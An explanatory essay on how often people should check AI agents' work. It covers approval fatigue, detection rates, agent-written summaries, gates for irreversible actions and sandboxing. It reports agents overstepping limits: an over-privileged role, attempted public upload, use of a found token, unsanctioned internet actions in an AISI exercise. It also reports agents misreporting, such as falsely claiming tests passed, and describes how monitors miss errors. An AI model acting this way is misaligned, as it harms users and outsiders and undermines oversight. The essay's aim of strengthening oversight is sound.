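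GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. METR's revised tasks raised this estimate by 11 percent, to about 5 hours 20 minutes. Newer models have reached the limit of what these tasks can reliably measure. A step size based on one error in every eleven actions is therefore probably far too short for a current agent on similar work.

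A time horizon H would convert directly into an error rate if an agent had the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task. Its chance of success would then halve each time the task got longer by H, and it would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks 0.32 times as long as H. METR also measures the 80 percent horizon, so this prediction can be tested.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant error rate | 80% horizon measured |
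|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 280 min | 63 min |

The measurements for o3 and GPT-5 appear in a forum post, *tdko's Shortform*. The first three rows use METR's original tasks. The last row uses METR's revised set and predates a correction that lowered some recent estimates by up to a fifth, which is too little to close the gap.

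All four models fail on short tasks more often than a constant error rate predicts. One explanation is that tasks differ in more than length. Suppose an agent always fails a quarter of tasks, however short, but almost always completes the others unless they are very long. Its 50 percent horizon could be many hours, but it would have no 80 percent horizon. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 fit this explanation. According to a comment on its time horizon, it completed about a quarter of the tasks that take a human two to four hours, but about half of those that take four to sixteen. There may have been few tasks of each length, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its horizon is wide, running from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

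An agent's average error rate may therefore not match its error rate on either the work it does well or the work it cannot do. Besides limiting repeated mistakes, a short first block helps the supervisor tell which kind of work the agent has been given.

Time horizons also measure how long tasks take humans, while the rule uses errors per action. Suppose Claude Opus 4.5 takes 300 actions on a task that would take a human 4 hours 49 minutes, and proportionally fewer on shorter tasks. The 50 percent horizon then implies an error in about 0.23 percent of actions, and the 80 percent horizon implies 0.8 percent. With the timings from the image-editing example, the best step sizes are 26 and 14. If 26 is right and the supervisor uses 14, the extra time is only about 20 percent higher than necessary. Neither step size helps if the agent cannot do the task at all.

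### Estimating the error rate during the work

A supervisor can avoid much of this uncertainty by counting errors in the agent's own work. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with an estimate from benchmarks and updating it as the user confirms or corrects actions. They treat the starting estimate as a number of imaginary earlier actions, some right and some wrong.

Suppose the supervisor starts with a count of nine correct actions and one error, an estimated error rate of 10 percent. With the same timings as before, the best step size is about 4. After 40 more actions with one error, the total is two errors in 50 actions, so the estimated rate falls to 4 percent and the best step size rises to 6. After another 200 actions without an error, the estimated rate is 0.8 percent and the best step size is 14.

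This makes checks frequent at first and rarer as the agent proves reliable. One participant in the trial compared it to working with a new employee, whose intermediate work people want to see until they trust the result. It also fits the finding that checks saved the most time when the error came early.

The count should include only actions that someone has checked or a reliable test has confirmed. If the supervisor counts every action without a complaint as correct, unnoticed errors will make the agent seem more reliable than it is, and the blocks will grow without good reason. Past successes become less relevant when the agent moves to a different kind of work or a website it uses changes its layout. The supervisor should then give the old count less weight and return to shorter blocks.

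## Do people still catch errors when they are asked often, or shown a long block?

The rule for the best step size assumed that every check finds every error. In practice, a supervisor can miss an error, and the agent then builds on it until a later check finds it.

The rule can be adjusted for this. Let h be the *detection rate*, the chance that a check finds an error in the work so far. If each later check is as likely to find the error as the first, the supervisor needs 1/h checks on average. Between the error and its discovery, the agent takes about k(1/h − 1/2) actions instead of k/2. The best step size becomes

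k* = √(c / (q(r + d)(1/h − 1/2)))

The other symbols mean the same as in the original rule. With the image-editing timings and one error in a thousand actions, the best block was 39 actions long. If each check finds only half of the errors, the best length falls to about 23 actions.

A lower detection rate therefore calls for more frequent checks only if h stays the same as checks become more frequent. If people read less carefully when the agent interrupts them more often, shorter blocks may leave more errors in the work. The formula also assumes that people review accumulated work. Someone who approves single actions usually has only one chance to catch an error, because the next request shows a different action.

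### What people do with approval requests

Most of the data on approvals in everyday use comes from companies that sell agents. One such agent is Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes and runs software on the user's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default for permission before most commands and changes to files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of these requests. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97 percent.

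Many users arranged to see fewer requests. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without permission. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour among OpenAI staff who use the company's coding agent, Codex. A "sizable minority" allowed every command that began with "python".

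If a company requires approval for every action, some users may therefore find the requests so tiresome that they turn them off, leaving no approval at all.

Habits also change with experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of their sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

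Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruptions don't show how many errors people caught. Users supplied missing information or a correction in 32 percent of interruptions, and in 17 percent they stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who auto-approve every action can object only by interrupting, so some of the increase may be objections they would otherwise have made by rejecting a request. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

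### Why a high approval rate does not prove inattention

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether a user is catching harmful requests. Suppose 3 requests in every 100 are harmful. A perfectly attentive user rejects those three and approves 97 percent. A user who rejects three requests at random also approves 97 percent, but lets through nearly all of the harmful ones.

OpenAI's data suggests that most approval requests are harmless. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company, 720 would have needed a person's permission. A second AI model judged these instead and rejected seven, about 1 percent. If the model was roughly right, a careful person would have approved about 99 percent of them. However, the model missed about 10 percent of the actions in a set of artificial cases where an agent went too far.

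To measure attention, researchers have to plant known errors and count how many people catch. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, recruited by an outside company, who knew they were in a coding study. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Testers caught about 17 percent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

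These figures are the most direct evidence that frequent requests wear down attention, but they need some caution. Anthropic published them to support replacing human approval with an automatic check. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than people at work, although they knew they were being evaluated. The people who had answered 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the fall. Anthropic's article also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, which makes the detection rate hard to interpret, since a tester who rejected everything would have caught every dangerous command.

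The same article also compares real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automatic checks. This evidence is weaker because users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model judged the harm.

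Research outside these companies points in the same direction. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, summarises earlier findings, mostly from outside software development, that showing people a permission request does not ensure they understand it and that people pay less attention to a warning when it is repeated. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds this into a mathematical model of a reviewer who gets tired. In the model, more requests improve oversight up to a point and then make it worse, and an attacker can exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests. Turan says these model results still need to be tested in a study with people.

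*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept what a machine produces without checking it enough, helps to explain why people approve harmful actions. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review treated both automation bias and complacency as problems of attention. More recent work suggests automation bias extends to code written with AI. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure.

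In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If the same is true of an agent's dangerous requests, improving the agent could make its supervisor worse at catching the few errors that remain.

This also affects how researchers should test approval systems. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), each participant dealt with 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the task required. This design allows a fair comparison between kinds of approval because everyone faces the same known errors. But with errors in more than a third of the actions, people may be more alert than they would be at work, where perhaps one request in a hundred is harmful.

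### What people miss in long records

Longer blocks reduce the number of interruptions but leave more to read at each one. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied how people cope with this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). Twelve employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that showed them its plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. They ran three tasks at once, as people might when they leave an agent to work alone.

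In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it instead. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer.

In another task, the agent had to find all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website. Five of ten attempts were wrong, mostly because the agent did not scroll down to the appetizer section, although its heading was visible. The record listed what the agent had done, so participants had to work out what it had failed to do.

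Nine of the twelve participants complained that the record was wordy, repetitive or not divided into meaningful parts. One said it was hard to go back if they had not checked something immediately. Some noticed a possible problem and let it pass. One of them saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

Other small studies found similar behaviour. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes one in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details in the assistant's output. In another, seventeen developers said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

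People can still miss what an agent does when they watch it continuously. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), participants supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate users. One side of the screen showed the agent's plan in words and the other showed its actions. Eight participants described switching back and forth, and they often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Supervising took more mental effort, and focusing on the agent made people less aware of the manipulative designs.

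None of this evidence shows how human error detection changes with block length. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not vary the length of the record, and their participants were also dividing their attention between tasks. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) measured the effect of length more directly, but with AI agents reviewing code changes. Larger changes lowered the odds that the agents found a bug by about 41 percent, which would reduce an even chance of detection to 37 percent. AI agents don't tire, so fatigue cannot be the only reason that long changes are hard to check. The effect on people may be stronger or weaker.

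### An example with assumed detection rates

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions and gets four of them wrong. The supervisor can check each action, check blocks of 20, or check everything at the end. Each error falls into exactly one block. If the supervisor has one chance to catch each error, the expected number caught is four times the detection rate, regardless of the number of checks.

All the detection rates in this table are assumptions. The supervisor rushes through single actions in the first case and reads each one carefully in the second.

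| Actions per check | Checks | Detection if rushed (assumed) | Errors caught | Detection if careful (assumed) | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 15% | 0.6 | 80% | 3.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 60% | 2.4 | 60% | 2.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 20% | 0.8 | 20% | 0.8 |

If the rushed supervisor spends three seconds on each action, the 200 checks take ten minutes. Reviewing ten blocks of 20 actions for one minute each takes just as long and catches four times as many errors, so blocks of 20 are better in the first case.

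A careful supervisor who checks every action catches more errors, but 200 checks at 15 seconds each take 50 minutes. They might stay this attentive when comparing payments with invoices, where each action can be understood on its own and the right answer is beside it. It would be much harder with 200 software commands, most of them routine.

The count leaves out rework. When the supervisor reviews actions in blocks of 20, each error caught means repeating about ten actions on average. If errors only waste time, catching four times as many will usually be worth repeating those actions.

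A team can replace the assumed rates with its own by planting known errors in copies of old records. If its reviewers find 12 out of 20, the estimated detection rate is 60 percent, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from about 40 to 80 percent. The team should spread the planted errors thinly among ordinary work, since reviewers who expect an error in every record will probably look harder than usual.

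### Fewer requests through sandboxing

A supervisor can avoid many approval requests without giving up control by putting the agent in a *sandbox*, a boundary that the operating system enforces. For example, the agent might be able to change files only in one folder and connect only to approved servers. It then needs permission only to cross the boundary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84 percent in the company's own use. The article cites "approval fatigue" as a reason for sandboxing, meaning that people who constantly click "approve" may stop paying close attention to what they approve.

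With that reduction, someone who would have answered 100 requests answers 16. If attention falls after about 50 requests, as it seemed to among Anthropic's testers, the agent can do roughly six times as much work before the supervisor's attention drops.

In OpenAI's snapshot, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, so a person would have had to answer requests for only the other 720, or about one in every 14 actions. If the seven actions the second model rejected were the only harmful ones, harmful actions made up 0.07 percent of all actions but would have made up about 1 percent of the requests. That higher share should help reviewers catch them if people miss rare targets more often. Neither company's figures show whether people read the remaining requests more carefully.

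A sandbox limits where an agent can do damage, but it does not make the work correct. An agent can misread the dates in 40 files without leaving its folder or triggering an approval request. Sandboxing replaces some approvals, but someone still has to review the work.

Both companies now let a second model answer most of the remaining requests. Anthropic's model blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the test where people caught 13.6 percent. An earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic said then that the automatic check might be a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every request.

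### What the reviewer should see

Even when an agent asks for approval less often, its designers have to decide how to present its work at the remaining checks. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three kinds of summary with twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in their first study. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions. Another was a short text that explained the answer and linked to screenshots. The third listed the requirements for the answer as a checklist, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests to the aquarium. The researchers prepared all three by hand.

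| Summary | Correct judgments when the answer was wrong | Correct judgments when the answer was right | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 |

The flowchart did worst on wrong answers. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong price, and a diagram of the plan does not show that mistake.

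The checklist looks better, but each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, and only three of them, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Participants also took longest with the checklist. They had trouble connecting its separate items to what the agent had done, and they checked the full record more often than with the other summaries.

The researchers then combined the checklist with a better view of the process and tested the new design against the original display, again with twelve people. Participants found errors faster with the new design, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the original display were. Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy, but the result gives reason not to judge a display by how well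 informed its users feel.

The rise in confidence also matters for step size, because a supervisor who feels that reviews are going well may lengthen the blocks while still missing as many errors as before.

#### Approving a plan

Another remedy is to have the supervisor approve a plan before work starts. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they see, compared with 3 percent of requests to carry out single actions, so they evidently do not approve plans automatically. But users can also reject a plan because they want a different approach or have changed their minds, so the higher rejection rate does not prove that they catch more errors.

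Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that developers plan work with agents and also set limits beforehand, watch the agent work and review the results. Approving a plan, like any advance approval, cannot replace the later review. People also change what they want once they see results, as several of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants did when they saw a restaurant's menu. Her team cites an earlier study in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

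#### Tests and grouped actions

Test results are quick to read, and a failed test can direct the supervisor to a problem that would be hard to spot in a long record. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports Dhanorkar and colleagues' finding that developers struggled to review unfamiliar code from agents and sometimes relied on passing tests as evidence that it was correct. Relying on tests is reasonable if someone other than the agent chose them and the agent could not change them. Otherwise, the agent may have built the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests.

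A supervisor who tests the program also learns little about what the agent did while writing it. The code may work perfectly even if the agent deleted an unrelated file. The supervisor therefore needs a separate list of changes the agent made outside the program.

Grouping similar actions can shorten that list. If an agent is about to rename 40 files, one table of old and new names is easier to check than 40 requests, and a file that would go to the wrong folder stands out. Little direct evidence supports grouping. Two of the twelve participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's first study said they would like the agent to combine its questions into one interruption, but the study did not test whether combining them helped people catch errors.

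The grouping should depend on what the actions do, not on how the commands begin. The rules that allow every "python" command are dangerous because they allow a program that deletes a folder as well as one that tidies a table. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes designing approval around consequences, because an action that is acceptable by itself can complete a forbidden workflow. For example, copying customer records into a report may be fine, and so may publishing a report, but a supervisor who sees both actions together will notice that the agent is about to publish customer records.

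### When the agent writes the summary

An agent's summary can hide the mistakes its supervisor is looking for. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant ended up ordering garlic puffs and fries with a pizza. The agent reported in its log that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

A checklist or summary that relies on the agent's record will repeat any false claims in it. To imitate such a summary, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ticked a requirement on their checklists if the agent had recorded it as complete, even when it wasn't.

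The agent may also leave out a decision it does not treat as important. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents tests for systems that monitor long runs. In one example, the agent omits a scoring rule, and in another it changes the measure of success without disclosing the change. A supervisor who saw only the final score would have no reason to suspect either. Another test uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent did. Before seeing the objection, the monitor has to identify the decision that needed confirmation, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. If a monitor can do this reliably, the supervisor can read a few important decisions with the evidence for each, instead of the whole record or the agent's own selection.

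When Anthropic's engineers built their automatic check, they hid the agent's explanations from the checking model so that these could not lead it to approve a bad action. They also hid the results of commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions. When they put both back, the model did worse on their examples of agents going too far. The experiment did not test the two changes separately and involved no human reviewers, but a good explanation can persuade people too.

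Supervisors should still read agents' summaries, because without one they face the long record that people in the first Magentic-UI study found so hard to use. A summary is most useful as a guide to independent evidence, such as the cart itself in the pizza order.

Links to evidence are not enough if people don't open them. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants accepted wrong answers because supporting evidence was present, and several did not look at every screenshot. The display should therefore put the decisive evidence next to the claim and mark anything the agent looked for but could not find.

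*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72 percent of the failed runs it examined, the record contradicted the agent's error before the run failed. In 88 percent of those cases, no agent acted on the contradiction. It also reports that a checker with only the information the first agent had adds little, while independent judges and fresh checks of the agent's environment could detect most of the errors. These findings concern AI agents checking each other's work. The equivalent for a human reviewer is to look at the current state of the files or website before reading the agent's explanation.

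## Which actions should stop an agent whatever the step size?

A reviewer who compares an agent's report with the files can find a mistake and have the work redone. This doesn't help if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a database or sent a confidential letter to the wrong client.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model counts only time. It leaves out other consequences of errors, such as the fee for changing a wrongly booked flight, an email sent to the wrong person or a permanently deleted file. They suggest that future work explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

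The square-root rule for the step size cannot supply such checks. Under that rule, an error does more damage in a longer block because the agent builds more work on it. But deleting a database does the same damage whether the next review comes after one action or after forty. Adding this damage to the formula raises the total equally for every block length, so the rule would give an agent the same step size whether or not it can delete databases.

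### One payment among fifty actions

Suppose an agent needs 50 actions to process a supplier's invoice and update the accounts (the numbers here are invented). Action 37 is a bank payment that nobody can reverse. Each action has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and if any of the first 37 is wrong, the payment will be for the wrong amount or go to the wrong account.

Suppose the supervisor reviews the work after every ten actions and finds every error. When the agent makes the payment, the supervisor has not yet reviewed the seven actions from 31 to 37. The chance that the payment is wrong is 1 − 0.99⁷, or 6.8 percent. The review after action 40 will reveal any error, but only after the money has been sent.

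If the supervisor instead checks once, just before the payment, they can review all the earlier work and the proposed payment. The table compares these two arrangements with two others. In the last column, each check covers all the work so far and has an 80 percent chance of finding each error.

| Checks | Stops | Wrong payments if checks find every error | Wrong payments if checks find 80% of errors |
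|---|---|---|---|
| Review after every ten actions | 5 | 6.8% | 9.1% |
| Review after every action | 50 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Approval before the payment only | 1 | 0% | 7.1% |
| Review after every ten actions and approval before the payment | 6 | 0% | 1.9% |

A perfect review after every action still leaves a 1 percent risk that the agent gets the payment itself wrong, and no step size removes that risk as long as the checks come afterwards.

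The single approval works much less well when the supervisor can miss errors. The supervisor then has only one chance to find an error made anywhere in 37 actions, and the result is only slightly better than with five reviews. Combining the two works best because the reviews remove most of the older errors before the payment comes up for approval. Adding the single approval to the five reviews reduces wrong payments from 9.1 percent to 1.9 percent.

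That reduction is worth an average of $720 on a $10,000 payment, which easily justifies a few minutes of attention, but only 72 cents on a $10 payment. Averages are a poor guide, however, when a single loss would be ruinous. A company that loses its only customer database may not survive long enough to benefit from the time it saved on other tasks.

These stops can be infrequent. Anthropic examined 998,481 actions by its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8 percent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that stopped only for those would stop about once in 125 actions. The estimate is rough because an AI model labelled each action in isolation and could not always tell real work from tests. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the irreversible share may be higher in sales or finance.

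### Recognising an action that cannot be undone

The simplest detector is a fixed rule based on the type of action. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends letting agents read data freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and setting stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. This is one large provider's advice and doesn't show how well the approach works. The guidance also recommends using fixed rules to make the final decision about how risky an action is. A language model that reads the same material as the agent could follow instructions that an attacker has planted there.

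A fixed rule fails when the type of action doesn't reveal its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that programmers use to clear out temporary files and rebuild a program. In one project it deletes only the temporary files, but in another, with different clean-up instructions, it deletes the program's source code and its history. A person who sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

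Rules can also stop an agent needlessly, for example before it deletes a file that has a good copy. A better detector also checks the files' current state. Anthropic now does this in Claude Code for commands that could discard unsaved changes. Before the agent runs one, the model that checks the command is given information about which changes are at risk.

An agent should stop before any action that affects other people, even one it could reverse, because the user may have no right to approve it. In one incident at Anthropic, a user told an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a task running on a shared computer system. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to a colleague. The system's ownership records can catch this kind of mistake, but they don't help when the people affected own nothing in the system, such as customers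 who receive a wrong bill. In those cases, someone has to specify in advance which actions affect outsiders, and the agent should send its approval request to a person who is responsible for them.

### New permissions and data that leaves the system

An agent's request for more access is easy to detect because another program has to grant it. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and an automatic check flagged the mismatch.

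The detector fails if the agent finds access it can use without asking. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested coding agents on small projects, some of which contained access tokens, which work like passwords. In all five runs without a file of project rules, one agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, used a token it had found. In five runs with the rules file, it tried once, and a filter blocked the attempt. Five runs are too few to show that the rules file caused the change. It is safer to keep credentials the agent doesn't need out of its reach.

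Software that controls network connections can detect outgoing data, but it has to check the destination as well as the action. Sending code to a public repository may be a leak, even though sending it to a team's private one is routine. An agent may also switch from a private destination to a public one even when it isn't trying to cause harm. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.

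Harmful sequences of individually acceptable actions are harder to detect. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads private data, sends it elsewhere and then erases the traces. A gate that checks each action separately will allow the first step and may allow the second. Wu and colleagues partly address this by listing what a process read before it tried to send anything. But the list links only actions by the same process, so the approver has to use the session history to spot a chain spread over several commands.

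### Leaving the plan or exceeding the budget

An agent should also stop if it is about to do something outside the agreed plan. Detecting this takes judgement, because every plan leaves details open. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of a program's code), and it set out to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

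Anthropic uses an AI model to decide whether the user has authorised an action. In most of the failures the company examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised. It treated a loosely worded request, or earlier approval of a similar action, as permission. A more specific plan would make the decision easier. If the plan names the three branches to delete, a simple program can stop the agent before it deletes a fourth.

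A departure from the plan can be far more serious than a misread request. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of those runs, and some of these actions targeted real people and organisations. Seventeen of the 19 came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, and most were part of one sustained line of activity. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

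These figures are not estimates of how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs faulty instructions made the task look impossible by the intended route. But the agents were pursuing the goal that AISI had set, and nobody had told them to act against outsiders. An error within a block can therefore breach the agent's scope as well as fail to advance the goal. A supervisor who counts only the actions that must be repeated would miss the most important part of the damage.

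Spending is easier to control, because a payment system can count it without interpreting anything. The usual weakness is a limit on each payment with no limit on the total. An agent limited to $100 per payment can make fifty payments of $99, a total of $4,950, without being stopped. The system therefore also needs a limit for the whole block and another for all agents that draw on the same account. A $60 payment to the wrong person can still pass all three limits.

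### When the agent is unsure

Only the agent can report some kinds of doubt, such as not knowing which of two customers the user meant. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35 percent of its stops and asked for approval before acting in 11 percent. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

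An agent that is confident and wrong will not stop. Dhuri gave agents programming tasks and judged the results with hidden tests. In 11 of 36 steps with the rules file, OpenAI's Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although the program passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. Codex had followed a general rule in the file and added a requirement that was not in the task. Its own tests passed, so it had no sign of the mistake. The 11 steps came from only four projects, in which later steps inherited the first mistake. The other three agents handled the conflicting instructions as Dhuri intended.

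An agent's doubt is a good reason to add a stop, but required stops should generally stay in place even when the agent is confident. For example, a payment that needs approval should still need it when the agent reports that it has checked everything.

### How well do selective gates work?

A *gate* is a check that a certain kind of action must pass before the agent can carry it out. Researchers have tested several designs, and nearly all use a program or an AI model instead of a human.

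Dhuri's gate was a fixed filter that blocked forbidden requests to a simulated service. Agents behind the filter made 11 forbidden requests, in 5 of 90 steps, and it blocked them all. Without the filter, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. The counts are small, all the attempts behind the filter came from one agent, and the two groups had different instruction files, so the results don't measure how much harm such a gate prevents. The filter was reliable because Dhuri had built the forbidden routes himself and could list them in advance.

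When nobody can list the forbidden actions, the designers of a gate have to weigh missed dangers against false alarms. Anthropic lets its agent freely read files and edit those inside the project, and sends riskier actions to a model for review. A quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of real cases of an agent going too far. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised the share of missed cases to the 17 percent mentioned earlier.

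In 10,000 harmless actions, a human approver would get about 850 needless requests from the quick look alone and about 40 from the two together. A company could choose the more cautious setting for payments and the quieter one for routine commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

#### Judging effects instead of commands

Wu and colleagues built Caper, a gate that checks a command by its effects. Caper saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command in the workspace and records the effects. A model then compares the effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them; otherwise it restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason for the refusal.

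On 682 tasks with a hidden danger, 6.7 percent ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8 to 21.2 percent with six existing systems. In another 102 tasks, a harmless-looking command ran a tool that destroyed files. Of these, 7.8 percent ended in harm with Caper and 35.3 to 94.1 percent with the other systems. Each dangerous task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, and Caper blocked only 1 percent of the safe versions. The gates that relied on the text tended to block both versions or neither.

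These results support showing an approver the effects of an action whenever it can be rehearsed, but they come from AI approvers, and each system attempted each task only once. The method also cannot undo anything that has left the workspace, so Wu and colleagues switched off outside network access. Sending an email or making a bank payment would still need approval beforehand.

#### Checks before write actions

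*Write actions* are actions that change something, such as booking or cancelling a flight. *Think Before You Act* (October 2026) tests JevAct, a gate for these actions. Before each write, a program checks the action against the records, for example to see whether a booking is recent enough to cancel. A second model answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer has confirmed the details. If either finds a problem, the agent gets an explanation and may revise the proposed action.

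In simulated airline customer service, the gate raised the success rate of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, from 50 to 72 percent in a single round of 50 tasks. The program's checks alone raised it to 68 percent. Sending every write back once, without checking whether it was right, gave no improvement. In a repeat with three attempts at each task, sending every write back raised the share of tasks that GPT-4.1 solved on all three attempts from 26 to 28 percent, while the full gate raised it to 40 percent.

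For another model, gpt-oss-120b, the blanket re-check worked as well as the full gate. The airline results were also mixed. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose for four of the six models and fell for the other two.

On 260 recorded write actions, the second model caught 32 of the 101 wrong ones and mistakenly flagged two of the 159 correct ones. Of the wrong actions, 42 failed none of its questions, because the questions covered the airline's policy and not what the customer had asked for. After two revisions, the gate also lets the agent's next proposal through without another check.

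These tests involved no human approvers and measured completed tasks, not lasting harm, so they cannot show how many wrong payments a human would stop. They do suggest that a pause alone does not always help, since GPT-4.1 gained almost nothing from a second chance without an explanation. A customer who sees a proposed booking might notice mistakes that the policy questions missed, because the customer knows what they asked for. That advantage disappears if the request shows only the command's name, or if the customer approves it without reading. A human approval step for an irreversible action should not copy JevAct's final step, which lets an action through if the agent persists.

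### Limiting what a block can affect

One reply is that a supervisor should limit the damage an agent can do and then let it work for longer. The agent could work in a sandbox, spend from a small budget, or make its changes on a copy. If everything within a block is recoverable, mistakes again waste only time, and the square-root rule applies.

The invoice example shows why the argument is strong. Suppose the agent can only queue payments, not send them. An error in action 37 is then as easy to correct as any other, and the supervisor can space the reviews to save time. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier system, YoloFS, that does this for files. The agent works on a staged version, and a person reviews the accumulated changes before they take effect.

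Staging delays the stop until the changes leave the stage, when somebody still has to approve them. If 200 payments are in the queue by then, the approver may miss one that is wrong. A budget instead allows some loss but caps it. With a limit of $200 per block, the agent can lose at most $200 before the next check, though losses could reach $2,000 over ten blocks.

Limits also restrict useful work. Anthropic notes that each new capability in a sandbox needs its own configuration, and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. An agent that books travel needs that access. Its supervisor can limit which sites it uses and how much it spends, but a booking that nobody can cancel still needs approval.

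Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose writing down what an agent may do and where it must stop for a human, and having separate software enforce those limits so that they don't depend on the agent's self-restraint. Their prototype demonstrates parts of the design but is not yet evidence that it reduces harm.

#### When the limit fails

A limit may not cover what the agent does. In the AISI case, the harmful attempts went through the internet access that AISI had granted so that the agents could download tools. No agent broke out of the sandbox that separated it from the institute's other systems. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

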